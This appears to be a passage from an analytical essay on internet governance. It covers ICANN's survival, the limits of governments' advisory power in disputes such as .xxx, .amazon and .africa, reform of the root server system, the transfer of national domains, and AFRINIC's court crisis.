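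In the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), governments made the Internet Governance Forum permanent and repeated the Tunis commitment to enhanced cooperation. Instead of creating a governmental track, they asked the forum to work on "a dialogue among Governments with the participation of all stakeholders". CircleID describes the result as a success for the multistakeholder model and counts 51 uses of "stakeholder" and "multistakeholder", against 22 in the Tunis text. The count is weak evidence of support, because CircleID also acknowledges that many governments support the model only in words. Companies and civil society could not attend the governments' negotiations, even as observers.

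### Performance, power and the cost of leaving

Perhaps ICANN survived because it did its job well enough. The governments at Tunis said the existing arrangements worked well enough, and domain name prices had fallen. In *Declaring Independence in Cyberspace*, Mueller judges that running the registries without states now seems "clearly preferable to the alternatives". According to Georgia Tech's *How a Decades-Old Tech Battle Remains as Relevant Today as Ever*, he credits ICANN with staying neutral when it refused to remove Russian domains after the invasion of Ukraine. But he finds its policymaking cumbersome and its response to European privacy law slow.

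Good performance doesn't easily explain why ICANN's agreement was renewed in 2002, because its own supervisor thought it was performing badly. ICANN can also get credit for work that others did. The root servers ran well without any contract with ICANN. In June 2005 it had agreements with only 12 of the 243 country domains, yet names ending in the other 231 worked too. Adequate performance did matter, because the root never broke down and critics therefore had no crisis that would have made a replacement urgent.

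American power explains more. Drezner (2004), in *The Global Governance of the Internet*, argued that great powers remain in charge even where private bodies do the work, since they delegate when it suits them. Krasner (1991), in *Global Communications and National Power*, had shown why power matters so much in communications. States usually gain by using the same system, but they disagree about which one. Suppose that the United States prefers the existing root and other states prefer one under the UN. With invented numbers, and the American payoff first in each cell, their choices look like this:

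| | Others use the existing root | Others use a UN root |
|---|---|---|
| United States uses the existing root | 10, 6 | 1, 1 |
| United States uses a UN root | 1, 1 | 6, 10 |

Once everyone uses the existing root, a state's payoff drops from 6 to 1 if it leaves alone. The same would be true if everyone used the UN root, so the payoffs don't determine which root prevails. Krasner argues that the stronger side does, for example by committing itself first and leaving the others to follow. NTIA did something close to this in 2005 when it announced that it would keep its existing role. Governments that disliked the arrangement still preferred it to a divided internet.

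The game also shows how closely power and path dependence can resemble each other. The American announcement had force because the payoff for a split was low, and a split became more damaging as more of the world came online. A state would do worse by leaving alone, but a large enough coalition could gain. If we assume that a group with a share *s* of the internet gets 10*s* from its own root, it does better to leave once *s* exceeds 0.6. China and Russia together fell far short of that share, and the governments that might have made up the difference, such as those in Europe, did not want to join them.

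Moving the machines is easy, as Postel showed over six days in 1998. A split causes problems once the two lists diverge, and it is hard to get everyone to move together.

The explanations make different predictions when power shifts. Taylor calculated that the American share of the world's internet users fell from nearly a third in 2000 to less than a tenth in 2013, by which time China had more users than the United States. If the arrangement simply followed power, it should have moved towards the state control through the UN that China wanted, but it did not. Taylor takes this as a sign of path dependence. User numbers may, however, be the wrong measure of power here, because American control rested on contracts and on the location of the root server operators, and those had hardly changed.

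Taylor tested path dependence against the influence of states, companies and technical experts, and concluded that all four had shaped ICANN. She saw the clearest sign of path dependence at the NetMundial conference in Brazil in April 2014, where China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan proposed a UN framework but the meeting endorsed a global multistakeholder model. A British official said there that it was "much more difficult to develop a new and better model" than to keep the existing one, which seems to describe switching costs.

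Taylor infers path dependence from the fact that people kept or slightly amended what they had when change was possible. But the same evidence would appear if the United States had blocked the alternatives, and a month before the meeting NTIA had announced that it would accept no intergovernmental successor. It would also appear if most participants thought the existing body was good. Persistence alone therefore cannot show path dependence. The Commerce statement of 2002 is better evidence of self-reinforcement, because officials gave the cost of change as a reason to continue with an organisation that had disappointed them.

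None of this easily explains why Washington gave up its position. Becker (2019), in *When public principals give up control over private agents*, calls the decision a puzzle because the United States lost both a source of power and its means of holding ICANN to account. Becker argues that governments can have incentives to leave control with private stakeholders. Here the incentive seems fairly clear. After the Snowden disclosures, American oversight had become the best argument for handing the root to the UN. By ending that oversight, the Obama administration removed the argument while choosing the successor. Taylor's view is much the same, that this was the best result the United States could get under pressure. On this reading, the United States was using its power when it made the transfer, and its more important decision was to refuse an intergovernmental successor.

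The 2025 review partly tests the idea that ICANN depends on American protection. The United States voted in April against a UN resolution preparing the review and came close to rejecting the final text, yet the outcome left ICANN's role unchanged. However, the United States still supported the multistakeholder approach, so nobody has yet seen how ICANN would fare against American opposition.

### The operator and the authoriser

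The four tests give different results for ICANN, the operator, and for the US government, which was the authoriser until 2016.

ICANN passes the test of choice, because the Geneva plan of 1997 was a real rival. It also passes the test of mechanism, though less clearly than the single root does. It inherited the people who knew how to keep the lists, and registries, companies and governments then spent years learning its procedures and negotiating with it. Moving to the ITU, the existing alternative, became harder as the internet grew. Since 2016, formal procedures for replacing the operator of the lists have made that change easier, at least on paper. ICANN does not meet the requirement that its original reason has gone, because somebody still has to keep one consistent root. So ICANN is path-dependent and may be locked in, but its survival does not prove lock-in.

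The American role also began with a choice that could have gone otherwise, and it outlasted its reason. The role was meant to end once ICANN was stable. In 2009 the Commerce Department stopped setting deadlines for ICANN to prove itself, but it kept authorising changes to the root for another seven years. The role fails the other two tests. Growing use of the internet made it harder for other states to leave the root, but it did not make the American position harder to give up. If anything, it brought more objections from abroad. When the administration decided to give up the role, the handover took two years and users noticed nothing. The role had lasted because the United States wanted to keep it.

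The Empowered Community, ICANN's new authoriser, may be harder to remove than the United States was. The United States could end its role by letting a contract expire, but the rules that set up the Empowered Community are among ICANN's "Fundamental Bylaws", which can change only if three-quarters of the board and the community itself approve.

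## How much say did governments gain inside ICANN?

The White Paper of 1998 let government officials advise the new corporation but gave them no vote on its board, and they still have none. However, the board now has to do more before it can reject their advice, and no other advisory group in ICANN gets quite the same treatment.

### Advice that is costly to refuse

Governments act inside ICANN mainly through its Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC). Under the GAC's *Operating Principles* (2025), any national government or "distinct economy" may join. The second term lets the committee avoid ruling on what counts as a state, much as the ISO list did for Postel. Treaty organisations can take part as observers. In 2011 the committee represented more than a hundred governments and supranational bodies, according to the National Law Review. By spring 2026 it had 184 member governments and 41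 observers.

Members vote on their officers and their own rules, but their weightiest advice requires consensus, which means that no member formally objects. A single objection from any state, large or small, prevents consensus, and the chair then passes on the range of views.

ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* let the board reject consensus advice from the Governmental Advisory Committee only if at least 60 per cent of the board votes to do so. The board must tell the committee why, and the two sides must try in good faith to find a solution both accept. If they fail, the board can still reject the advice, but it must give its reasons again in the final decision.

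Until 2016 ICANN's board could reject advice from its Governmental Advisory Committee by a simple majority. ICANN's *Proposed Bylaws Amendments* (August 2014) would have raised the threshold to two-thirds. After objections and more than a year of drafting, it was set at 60 per cent instead. On a board of sixteen voting directors, this raised the number of votes needed from nine to ten, while two-thirds would have required eleven.

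The same reform narrowed the kind of advice that gets this treatment. Previously, the board had to seek a compromise over any advice it meant to reject. According to BTW Media, the drafters worried that governments might start adopting advice by majority vote and still oblige the board to negotiate. This was realistic because a simple majority of the members present can change the committee's rules. The drafters therefore required the board to seek a compromise only over advice that no member had formally opposed. According to ICANN's *Annex 11* (2016), the change created no new obligation to carry out the committee's advice.

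Governments have a vote in the Empowered Community, but they lose it when a challenge concerns their own consensus advice. If other groups want to overturn a rule that the board adopted largely on governments' advice, the governments' committee may comment, but its view does not count. The challenge then needs the support of three groups instead of the usual four, with no more than one objecting. Without this exception, governments could advise the board and then use their vote to protect the result.

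### Almost six years over .xxx

In 2004 a company called ICM Registry applied to run .xxx, a top-level domain for pornography. In April 2005 the chairman of the Governmental Advisory Committee told ICANN that no member had expressed specific reservations about any of that round's applications. On 1 June the board voted 6 to 3 to negotiate a contract with ICM. Several governments complained at the committee's next meeting, in July, and the American delegate replied that they'd had several chances to speak up.

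A month later the United States changed position. On 11 August the Commerce Department told the board that it had received nearly 6,000 letters and emails opposing the domain, and urged it to allow more time. The committee's chairman sent a similar request the next day, in a personal capacity. The board had expected to vote on the contract that week, but postponed the vote. A review panel later traced the American reversal to a campaign by conservative religious groups. In its declaration, which ICANN (2016) filed as an exhibit in another case, the panel also mentioned signs that Commerce might keep .xxx out of the root even if ICANN approved it. Unlike Sweden and Brazil, which could only object, the United States still had to authorise changes to the root.

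The Tunis summit was only months away, which made the board's position worse. Dropping .xxx would make ICANN look obedient to Washington, but going ahead would offend the governments whose tolerance it needed. ICANN's chairman, Vint Cerf, said, "We're damned if we do and damned if we don't." In March 2007 the board voted 9 to 5 to reject the application, partly because ICM had not resolved the committee's concerns.

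ICM then became the first to use ICANN's independent review process, which lets anyone harmed by a decision ask outside arbitrators whether ICANN broke its own rules. ICM filed in June 2008, and in February 2010 the panel ruled for it by two to one. The majority found that the board had decided in June 2005 that the application met the criteria, and that it had not reconsidered that finding in a neutral, objective and fair way. ICANN had to pay about $475,000 for the panel and reimburse ICM another $241,000 (Berkens, 2010, *Report Finds Against ICANN In Denying The .XXX Extension*).

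The ruling was only advisory, but in June the board accepted its main findings. Governments had not changed their minds. In a letter of 16 March 2011, the GAC (2011) said that it had no active support for .xxx and that some members were "emphatically opposed". The two sides failed to find a compromise, and two days after the letter the board approved the contract by 9 votes to 3, with 4 abstentions (ICANN, *Approval of ICM Registry Application for .XXX*, 2011). Murphy (2011) reported in *How ICANN overruled governments on .xxx* that this was the first time ICANN had explicitly overruled governments, and that the final consultation with them lasted ten minutes.

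Governments therefore delayed .xxx by almost six years and shaped its terms, since ICM had agreed to extra safeguards to answer their concerns, but they did not decide the outcome. Nine votes out of sixteen is 56 per cent, one vote short of today's threshold. It is unclear whether that threshold would apply, because the governments had agreed only that some members opposed the domain and others neither endorsed nor opposed it.

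### Brazil, Peru and .amazon

Amazon, the US retailer, applied for .amazon in 2012. Brazil and Peru objected to a company owning the name of the region they share with their neighbours. In 2013 the committee advised against the application, and in 2014 the board stopped it.

Amazon asked for an independent review and won. BTW Media reports that the panel told the board to reconsider promptly and to judge for itself whether good public-policy reasons justified a refusal. In October 2017 the board asked the committee for more information about those reasons, then looked for a compromise between the company and the members of the Amazon Cooperation Treaty Organization, the regional body of states around the Amazon River. In May 2019 the board accepted the commitments Amazon had offered and let the application proceed, although governments were still unhappy.

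A few South American states persuaded the committee to adopt their position, and the board deferred to it without asking for reasons. Governments therefore seemed at first to have the power to decide. Once the panel required reasons, a consensus among governments was no longer enough by itself, and the states were left with a delay and whatever they had gained from Amazon's commitments. The panel faulted the board for following governments without testing their case, whereas in 2007 the board had broken its rules by reversing its own finding about .xxx.

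### Africa's governments choose a registry

In 2012, two organisations applied to run the .africa domain. DotConnectAfrica, a trust registered in Mauritius, was founded by Sophia Bekele, who had campaigned for the domain for years. The other applicant was a South African registry backed by the African Union's executive commission. ICANN's rules for that round required applicants for a region's name to have the support of at least 60 per cent of the region's governments.

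In April 2013 the committee advised against DotConnectAfrica's application, and the board stopped it. DotConnectAfrica won an independent review in July 2015, when the panel found that the board had accepted the committee's advice without proper inquiry. ICANN had already signed a contract with the rival registry in March 2014. After the ruling, ICANN resumed evaluating DotConnectAfrica's application, but DotConnectAfrica still could not show enough government support. The rival kept its contract, and the domain went live in 2017. DotConnectAfrica also sued in California, where the court barred the case because DotConnectAfrica had told the review panel that it had no other forum.

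Governments came closer to deciding this dispute than the other two. Their committee's advice had the same status as its advice on .amazon, and in both cases a panel faulted the board for relying on it. But here ICANN also required applicants to have the governments' backing, so winning the review could not make up for lacking it. A consent rule like this gives states more say than any voting threshold on advice does, though it covers only geographic names.

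### Who turns up

Membership figures are a poor guide to how many governments take part. When the committee met the board in Brussels in early 2011 to discuss governments' objections to the programme for new domains, 37 members and observers attended and 2 more joined remotely, according to the GAC (2011). The committee had more than a hundred members, so well over half were probably missing. A year later in Costa Rica, the GAC (2012) counted 47 members and 3 observers in attendance.

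Membership has grown much larger since then, but engagement still seems low. At a session in June 2026, the committee's leaders reminded members to fill in a survey about how governments influence ICANN's policies. Only about 20 of the 225 members and observers had done so, and the leaders wanted around 50 (ICANN (2026)). Officials ignore surveys for many reasons, but a low response to one about their own influence suggests limited engagement.

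Governments lose influence when they miss a committee meeting. They cannot send a proxy, and decisions stand whether or not they attended. Consensus means that nobody objected, so an absent state has the same effect as one that agrees. A third of the members is a quorum, so 62 of the 184 could adopt consensus advice. Only members who are physically present can vote on changes to the committee's rules. Members also have little time to prepare, because the chair's call for topics and draft text goes out in the two weeks before a meeting, according to a March 2026 session recorded by ICANN (2026).

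The attendance counts do not separate rich members from poor ones, and a lack of staff has hurt both. In the .xxx discussions of 2005, the American delegate said that the relevant working group lacked the resources to give new domains enough attention, and Italy also blamed a lack of resources. But a ministry with one official covering telecoms, radio spectrum and the internet will presumably miss more than the United States does. Smaller states did best when they worked together. The Amazon states negotiated through their treaty organisation, and the African Union's commission gave its members a common position on .africa.

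### Too weak, too strong or captured?

The rules still support Brazil's comparison of governments to non-shareholders. A serving official cannot be a director, and under its own principles, the committee "is not a decision making body". During the .xxx dispute, Brazil also pointed out that the public would assume governments had discussed and approved the domain. Taking part without a vote can therefore lend legitimacy to decisions that governments never meant to endorse. Unlike non-shareholders, however, governments have powers at home. They can regulate registries or, as the committee warned over .xxx, block a domain within their borders.

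Others think governments have too much influence. CircleID's *Radical Shift of Power Proposed at ICANN* (2014) attacked the two-thirds proposal as a "governmental veto" that would turn ICANN into a regulatory agency. The Daily Signal, a conservative American news site, said the board had already been following the two-thirds rule informally. Susan Crawford, a director who voted for .xxx in 2007, told colleagues that ICANN should "resist efforts by governments to veto what it does". Mueller's research group, the Internet Governance Project, blamed ICANN's leaders for reopening the .xxx decision because the US government had changed its mind.

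The board approved .xxx and .amazon over government opposition, so governments have no veto under the rules. The word is a better description of the pressure they can apply. BTW Media argues that the consequences of refusing governments can change a proposal before anyone votes, and that a count of rejections would miss this. Its best example began in June 2023, when the committee advised ICANN not to use auctions to settle contests between commercial and non-commercial applicants for the same domain. A year later the board said it might not follow the advice, partly because it saw legal problems with drawing lots, the suggested alternative. After wider discussion the two sides agreed to keep the auctions but let applicants name a replacement domain in case of a clash. In January 2025 the board rejected the original advice and adopted this substitute. Governments changed the plan without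 getting what they had asked for, which seems typical of their influence under the 60 per cent rule.

Bekele, who runs the organisation that lost .africa, has a different complaint. In CircleID's *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory*, she argues that the review record shows a system captured by insiders. By her account, ICANN itself advised the African Union to join the committee and oppose her bid there, and evidence of staff misconduct never reached a trial. She also cites Dot Registry, which won its review and $235,000 in fees but still did not get its domains. The dispute over .persiangulf lasted eleven years and cost more than $274,000 in panel fees before the panel dismissed it in January 2026 because the claimant had not legally existed since 2018. Bekele was answering Charles Mok, a former ICANN volunteer leader, in an argument about AI governance. Mok accepted that her examples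 were true but said ICANN had at least included civil society from the beginning.

Bekele's examples are good evidence that winning a review often brings no remedy, but weaker evidence of capture. If ICANN did encourage the African Union to use the committee, it was also telling governments about a channel meant for them, and African states had their own reasons to want a say over who ran their continent's domain. ICM and Amazon both got their domains after winning reviews, which insiders in full control would probably not have allowed. But both companies could afford to fight for years. Bekele puts the legal cost of a review in the millions of dollars, more than most applicants from poor countries could pay.

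## Which parts of the internet's machinery opened to latecomers?

Governments' advice to ICANN has mostly concerned which new names may exist. Older parts of the system control access separately, and three of these arrangements date back to Jon Postel and the engineers around him, who had to find people to run the root servers, manage each country's domain and hand out IP addresses. The three have opened to latecomers to very different degrees. Twelve organisations, nine of them American, still run all the root servers. Kenya and South Africa recovered their domains from the people who first held them. Latin America and Africa gained their own address registries, but only after much of the address space had been allocated elsewhere.

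### Thirteen addresses

A root server publishes the root zone and answers queries from resolvers, the machines, usually at an internet provider, that look up names for users. When a resolver starts up, it asks one root server for the names and addresses of all the root servers. Engineers could count on every system to accept a reply of up to 512 bytes, which had room for at most thirteen servers, according to Huston (2025), in *The Governance of the Root of the DNS*. Geoff Huston is chief scientist of the Asia-Pacific address registry and sat in on the recent attempt to reform the root servers.

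The limit was a little looser than that. With the short names the servers have now, a list of thirteen takes up 436 bytes. A fourteenth server would have brought it to 467 bytes and a fifteenth to 498, which would still have fitted, with almost no room left.

Postel chose the root server operators informally, without contracts or payment. Huston had the impression that Postel looked for organisations that wanted the job, could do it, and were spread across the regions where the internet was growing. The last additions, in 1997, included RIPE NCC, the European address registry in Amsterdam, and the WIDE Project, a Japanese research group. Netnod in Sweden is the only other operator outside the United States. The American operators are Verisign, Cogent, ICANN, the Internet Systems Consortium, the University of Maryland, the University of Southern California, NASA, the Defense Department and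 an army laboratory. Verisign runs two servers, so there are twelve operators for thirteen addresses.

Since 1997 the list has changed only when one organisation took over another's server. An outsider could join this way but could not apply for a server. Verisign got its two by buying Network Solutions, Cogent took over the server of a bankrupt provider, and ICANN took one over from Postel's old institute.

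The limit of thirteen remains, although the technical reason for it has gone. The longer addresses of IPv6, the newer version of the internet protocol, push the reply past 512 bytes anyway. The list stays closed mainly because nobody has the job of opening it. Peter Koch, who works for Germany's domain registry, told a meeting in June 2026 that there was no procedure for removing an operator, adding one or choosing among candidates (ICANN's *ccNSO Joint Session with GNSO RySG* (2026)). Nothing in this history resembles Arthur's model, in which each new user makes leaving harder.

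### Copies without new operators

The pressure to open the list would probably have been much stronger if each of the thirteen addresses had belonged to a single machine. Engineers avoided this limit with anycast, which lets many machines share one address. If the Swedish operator wants to serve Kenya better, it can install a machine in Nairobi with the same IP address as its machine in Stockholm, and the Nairobi network announces that it can deliver traffic to that address. Routers send each query along the route that looks shortest, so a Kenyan resolver reaches the Nairobi copy without needing any information about the others.

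By March 2026 the twelve operators had more than 2,000 of these copies around the world. Hans Petter Holen, who runs RIPE NCC, gave that figure in ICANN's *Presenting the Functional Model for Root Server System Governance* (2026), the record of a session in Mumbai. He argued that a region can be served well without its own operator. He seems right about speed and reliability.

A country that hosts a copy of a root server gets faster answers, and its queries don't have to travel abroad. It gets no control over the machine, which the operator still runs, or over the contents of the root zone, which ICANN's procedures determine. The number of copies also depends on the operators. In February 2026 two groups representing African internet users and ICANN participants asked ICANN for a copy of its own root server in every African country that technically needed one, according to Domain Brief's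 *Afrikanische Nutzervertretung fordert Geld, der Vorstand antwortet mit einer Bestandsaufnahme* (2026). ICANN's chair, Tripti Sinha, replied almost seven months later. She listed what ICANN was already doing, including installing more copies, and promised nothing new.

A single root server operator can do little harm, because the root zone now carries a digital signature and a resolver that checks it will notice any tampering. The operators have more power together, as they showed in January 1998 when most of the servers switched to Postel's copy of the root. An operator's seat therefore matters most when people disagree about who should write the root zone, and a latecomer state is likely to care about such a disagreement.

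Huston thinks resolvers can bypass the operators. A resolver can download the entire root zone from anywhere, check the signature and then answer from its own copy, as Google's public lookup service already does. If every resolver did this, the twelve operators would matter much less, and so would who joins them. This would be a form of exit from the operators but not from ICANN, since everyone would still be using its root.

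### Twelve votes out of twenty-four

The root server operators themselves began the effort to write rules. In 2015, after the United States announced that it would give up its role in the root, the committee that represents the operators inside ICANN began asking who held them to account, and for what. It proposed a governance model in 2018. ICANN's board then set up a working group, which had to be re-formed in 2022. The group approved its final report on 18 February 2026, after 59 teleconferences, ten ICANN meetings and four workshops since the restart (Verd (2026), in *Root Server System Governance Working Group (GWG) Deliverables*).

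The group proposed a council with 24 votes. Each operator would have one vote, the generic-domain registries would share six, and the country-domain registries would share another six. The council would start without authority while its members agreed on rules, standards and money. It would gain the power to admit or remove an operator only in the last of three phases. The group's task was to design a structure, so it left the procedure for admitting and removing operators to the council.

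The operators could not be outvoted if they voted together, since the other members have only twelve votes. This follows from the group's makeup, as all twelve operators insisted on taking part directly. Huston thinks their participation made it practically impossible to do more than restate the status quo. Koch, who was also a member, agreed that no solution was possible without every operator at the table, but he treated this as a condition to work with. The people who would lose most from open admission helped to design it and would have half the votes on how it worked.

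The operators have a case, since the root has worked for more than three decades and each operator pays its own costs. ICANN's *The Root Server System Governance Structure* (2026) lists among the operators' principles that they must be "autonomous and independent". Twelve unrelated organisations are also harder for one government to control than a single body with a budget. But this independence means that nobody outside the group can insist on better service or a wider membership.

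Governments have no seats. When a participant at the session in Mumbai asked whether India would have one, Koch replied that no country would. Two days earlier, the operators' committee had introduced ICANN's Governmental Advisory Committee to how the root server system works, as recorded in ICANN's *GAC Meeting with the RSSAC* (2026).

In October 2026 governments gained the support of the Internet Architecture Board, a committee of senior engineers who oversee the development of internet standards. It told ICANN's board that the planned council could not hold root server operators to account but would give them secure funding and a practically guaranteed future. Domain Brief's *Das IAB stellt sich gegen das geplante Aufsichtsmodell für die Root-Server* reports that the engineers' conditions included seats for governments, internet users, standards engineers and the address registries. The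 engineers wanted these groups together to have as much voting weight as the operators or the domain registries. They also wanted an independent panel to hear appeals and a ban on double votes for companies such as Verisign, which runs root servers and .com. ICANN's board planned to discuss the model that month but had not announced a decision.

### How countries recovered their domains

Country domains were easier to open. Each country has its own code, so when Kenya changes the manager of .ke, no other country loses anything. Only the existing manager can lose, and Postel's 1994 memo had given that person something close to a veto.

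ICANN kept most of Postel's rule when it took over his work, but gave governments more weight. Its May 1999 policy made their wishes "a major consideration" in any transfer of a country's domain. In February 2000 the governments' committee adopted its own principles. Under these, each government is responsible for public policy on its domain, and ICANN is responsible for making the global system work.

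Both documents appear in IANA's *Report on Redelegation of the .ke Top-Level Domain* (2002), which shows how the procedure worked. Someone who wanted a domain transferred applied to the IANA staff at ICANN. The staff asked the current manager for comment and the applicant for evidence of support, and tried to get the two sides to agree. They mainly considered the applicant's technical competence and what the country's internet users and businesses wanted, and gave significant weight to the government's view. If they were satisfied, they wrote a report and ICANN's board voted. Until 2016 the US Commerce Department also had to approve the change to the root.

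### Kenya and South Africa

In April 1993 Postel's office assigned Kenya's .ke domain to two volunteers. Shem Ochuodho, a Kenyan computer scientist, was the administrative contact. Randy Bush, an American engineer, ran the registry free of charge, as he did for many other African domains. By the late 1990s Ochuodho was also a member of parliament, and Kenyan internet companies complained that he did not respond to them.

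In May 2000 some of them began planning a non-profit registry, and from October 2001 Kenya's communications regulator led the consultations. These led to the Kenya Network Information Centre (KENIC). The regulator promised it 10 million shillings, about $110,000, to get started. Internet providers offered engineers, and two recruits trained at Uganda's registry in Kampala.

KENIC applied for the domain on 9 June 2002, and IANA staff forwarded the request to Ochuodho the same day. He answered a month later that nobody had pointed out any substantial problem. In August ICANN officials met him in Nairobi. He said he suspected political motives, but agreed that within thirty days he would reach a settlement with KENIC, show significant support in Kenya, or give up the domain. He did none of these and did not contact them again. In October the government repeated its endorsement of KENIC. ICANN's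 board approved an agreement in November, and the transfer report followed on 20 December.

ICANN normally transferred a domain only if both sides agreed. In this case its staff overrode the holder, Ochuodho, because KENIC had support from providers, users and the government, and he had offered no rebuttal. This is the staff's own account, and ICANN had an interest in the outcome because the Commerce Department had criticised it in September for signing up so few managers of country domains. KENIC signed an agreement on the day of the report (ICANN (2002)). Even so, the many unanswered invitations on record would be hard to explain if Ochuodho had had many supporters.

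The South African government had to wait for control of .za. Postel's office had assigned .za in 1990 to a university network, UNINET, and Mike Lawrie took over managing the domain in 1994. By 1998 Lawrie himself was among those looking for a more suitable arrangement. According to IANA (2004), ICANN received a formal request to transfer the domain in 2001 but took no action because South Africans disagreed about what to do.

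In 2002 parliament passed an act naming a new non-profit, the .za Domain Name Authority, to take over the domain, but the act alone did not transfer it. Parliament revised the legislation, and Lawrie joined the panel that recommended the authority's directors and later its technical committee. By the time ICANN's board approved the transfer in November 2004, the government, Lawrie and South African internet users all supported it. Even with a law in place, South Africa's government needed about three years and the consent of an active opponent, while Kenya's succeeded in about six months against an opponent who stayed silent.

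The two governments gained authority over their national domains but did not take over running them. Kenya's recognised KENIC on the condition that it kept to its founding documents, and IANA's *Delegation Record for .KE* still names KENIC as the manager. Authority and operation are more clearly separated in South Africa. In June 2026 the .za authority was looking for a company to run commercial names such as co.za after the current contract ends in September 2027, according to ITWeb's *ZADNA searches for .za domain names operator* (2026). The authority can replace its operator by holding a tender, but nobody can replace a root server operator that way.

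### Registries for Latin America and Africa

IANA gives large blocks of internet addresses to regional registries, which pass smaller blocks to internet providers and other networks and record who holds what. Each registry's members, mostly those providers, elect its board and help make the region's rules. By the late 1990s there were three registries, for Europe, the Asia-Pacific and North America. Latin American networks applied to the North American registry, and African networks were divided among all three.

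A new registry had to meet a set of criteria called ICP-2, adopted on 4 June 2001. An applicant had to cover a region of roughly continental size, show broad support from the internet providers there, and let them set local policy. It also had to be neutral and technically capable, have a realistic budget, and follow the global rules on conserving addresses. The region's providers could block a new registry by withholding support, and ICANN could block it when making the final decision. The criteria did not require the consent of governments or of the networks that already held addresses. Latin America's registry, LACNIC, won recognition in 2002, and Africa's, AFRINIC, in 2005.

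Both regions gained the authority to run their registries and write the policies, but they could not get a fair share of the original supply of addresses. AFRINIC's members were still writing policy in November 2026, when six proposals were on the agenda in Cape Town (APO Group's *The African Network Information Centre (AFRINIC)* (2026)).

IPv4, the older kind of internet address, allows about 4.3 billion addresses, or 256 blocks of 16.8 million. By the mid-1990s IBM, Apple, Ford, General Electric and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) each held a whole block, and the US Defense Department held about a dozen. MIT's block came to more than a thousand addresses for every student. These grants were not unreasonable when made, because few people expected a shortage and anyone with a plausible need could get addresses. But the later registries could not take them back. In February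 2011 IANA gave out its last five blocks, one to each registry. AFRINIC, Africa's registry, had received other blocks since 2005, but its final share was the same size as MIT's holding. Africa then had about a billion people, so this came to one more address for every sixty of them.

IPv6 has enough addresses for everyone, but many networks still need IPv4 to reach sites and customers that have not moved to IPv6. An African company that starts today therefore has to find scarce IPv4 addresses, share them among many users, or buy them from someone who got them earlier.

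### AFRINIC in court

Scarcity made AFRINIC's remaining addresses valuable to people elsewhere. One member, Cloud Innovation, held many of them. The company belongs to Lu Heng, a Chinese address broker, according to the Internet Governance Project's *Has the Supreme Court of Mauritius Resolved AFRINIC's Governance Turmoil* (2025). AFRINIC tried to reclaim the addresses because it thought the company was misusing them. Cloud Innovation replied that it had acquired them legitimately and was entitled to keep them.

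CircleID's *More Than 80% of AfriNIC Addresses Detected Outside Africa* links Cloud Innovation to 81 per cent of the African registry's IPv4 addresses detected in use on other continents. The measurements show where the addresses are used, but whether the company broke its contract depends on the rules in force when it received them.

Cloud Innovation went to court in Mauritius, where AFRINIC is based, and in 2021 obtained an order that locked the registry out of its bank account. The company says that a court also barred AFRINIC that year from ending its membership or reclaiming its addresses. Further cases stopped elections, and AFRINIC had no functioning board from 2022 until September 2025. Too few board members remained to make decisions, so a court forbade them to make any, including hiring a chief executive. In its *AFRINIC crisis meeting presentation* (2025), ISPA, South Africa's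 association of internet providers, blames both sides. ISPA called AFRINIC's decision to go after Cloud Innovation a "big mistake", and the Internet Governance Project mentions corruption inside the registry.

On 12 September 2023 the court appointed a receiver, an outsider who would manage AFRINIC on its behalf, and told him to hold elections within six months. A rival faction blocked them. A later receiver organised a vote in June 2025, but several parties complained to the police about reported irregularities. The receiver annulled the election after ISPA, ICANN and the Mauritian government objected, and the court set a new deadline of 30 September (ISPA's *July 2025 AFRINIC crisis meeting* (2025)).

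ICANN's chief executive, Kurtis Lindqvist, then warned members against signing documents that gave others power to decide for them. Lindqvist (2025) wrote that a news outlet funded by Cloud Innovation's chief executive had published more than 50 articles about AFRINIC in two weeks while calling itself unbiased.

In September 2025 AFRINIC's members elected eight directors. Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments, had endorsed seven of them, according to Briefly's *AFRINIC has elected a board. Now the hard work begins*. Governments have no formal role in choosing the board, but here they may have had more influence than any vote in ICANN's advisory committee would have given them. The members may also have wanted the same candidates anyway.

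The lawsuits continued after the election. Cloud Innovation had petitioned in July for AFRINIC to be wound up, and it later challenged the new directors' appointment, opposed further allocations of addresses and resisted changes to the bylaws. In March 2026 AFRINIC told its members that the litigation had cost millions of dollars. AFRINIC is a party to the dispute, but its list of cases is specific. ICANN asked to join the winding-up case, and the prime minister of Mauritius had AFRINIC designated a "declared company", a special status under the country's company law.

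In August 2026 AFRINIC's board chose Mike Silber, a South African lawyer and former ICANN director, as chief executive from January 2027. It needed the receiver's consent (Domain Brief, *AFRINIC bekommt zum Januar wieder einen Geschäftsführer*, 2026). In October Cloud Innovation's name appeared in the Mauritian company register as a member of AFRINIC. This could matter because members under company law can vote and appoint directors, while the registry considers Cloud Innovation only a "resource member", a holder of addresses. The receiver demanded that the registrar remove the entry, and Cloud Innovation replied that the Supreme Court had ordered the entry in June 2025 (Nkosi, *Cloud Innovation and AFRINIC dispute membership entry on Mauritius register*, 2026). The receiver was still in place in mid-November.

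Africa's providers had therefore gained a registry that one member could paralyse through one country's courts. AFRINIC serves 54 countries, and 53 of them have no power over those courts. ICANN recognised the registry but could not overrule a judge. The Latin American registry entered under the same criteria and has had no comparable breakdown, so the criteria alone did not cause this one. A large stock of addresses worth money elsewhere, weak internal controls and a determined litigant probably contributed more.

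### Removing a registry

The 2001 criteria covered how to create a registry but not what to do if one failed. In October 2023, a month after AFRINIC went into receivership, the registries' joint executive council asked for a revision. One aim was to make it possible to withdraw recognition from a registry that did not do its job (ICANN's *Address Supporting Organization Information Session* (2026)).

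A council drawn from the five regions wrote the new text and held three rounds of public consultation. Under its draft, a registry's members can propose that the registry lose recognition if 25 per cent of them agree. Some commenters wanted a different threshold, but the council kept this one because it regarded derecognition as a last resort. It added that a proposal that fell short could still give ICANN or the other registries a credible reason to act (NRO's *RIR Governance Document Version 2 Status Report Q2 2026* (2026)).

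A high threshold protects a registry from a single hostile member, and AFRINIC's experience shows why that matters. But if a registry were too paralysed to hold an election, a quarter of its members would have to organise without its help. The drafters have since given their recommended text to the executive council, according to CADE's *ASO Address Council submits draft Regional Internet Registry governance framework*. Cloud Innovation's petition to dissolve AFRINIC returns to the Supreme Court of Mauritius in February 2027, according to CircleID's *The February Case That Could End Africa’s Internet Registry*.

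## What happened at other gates that could refuse entry?

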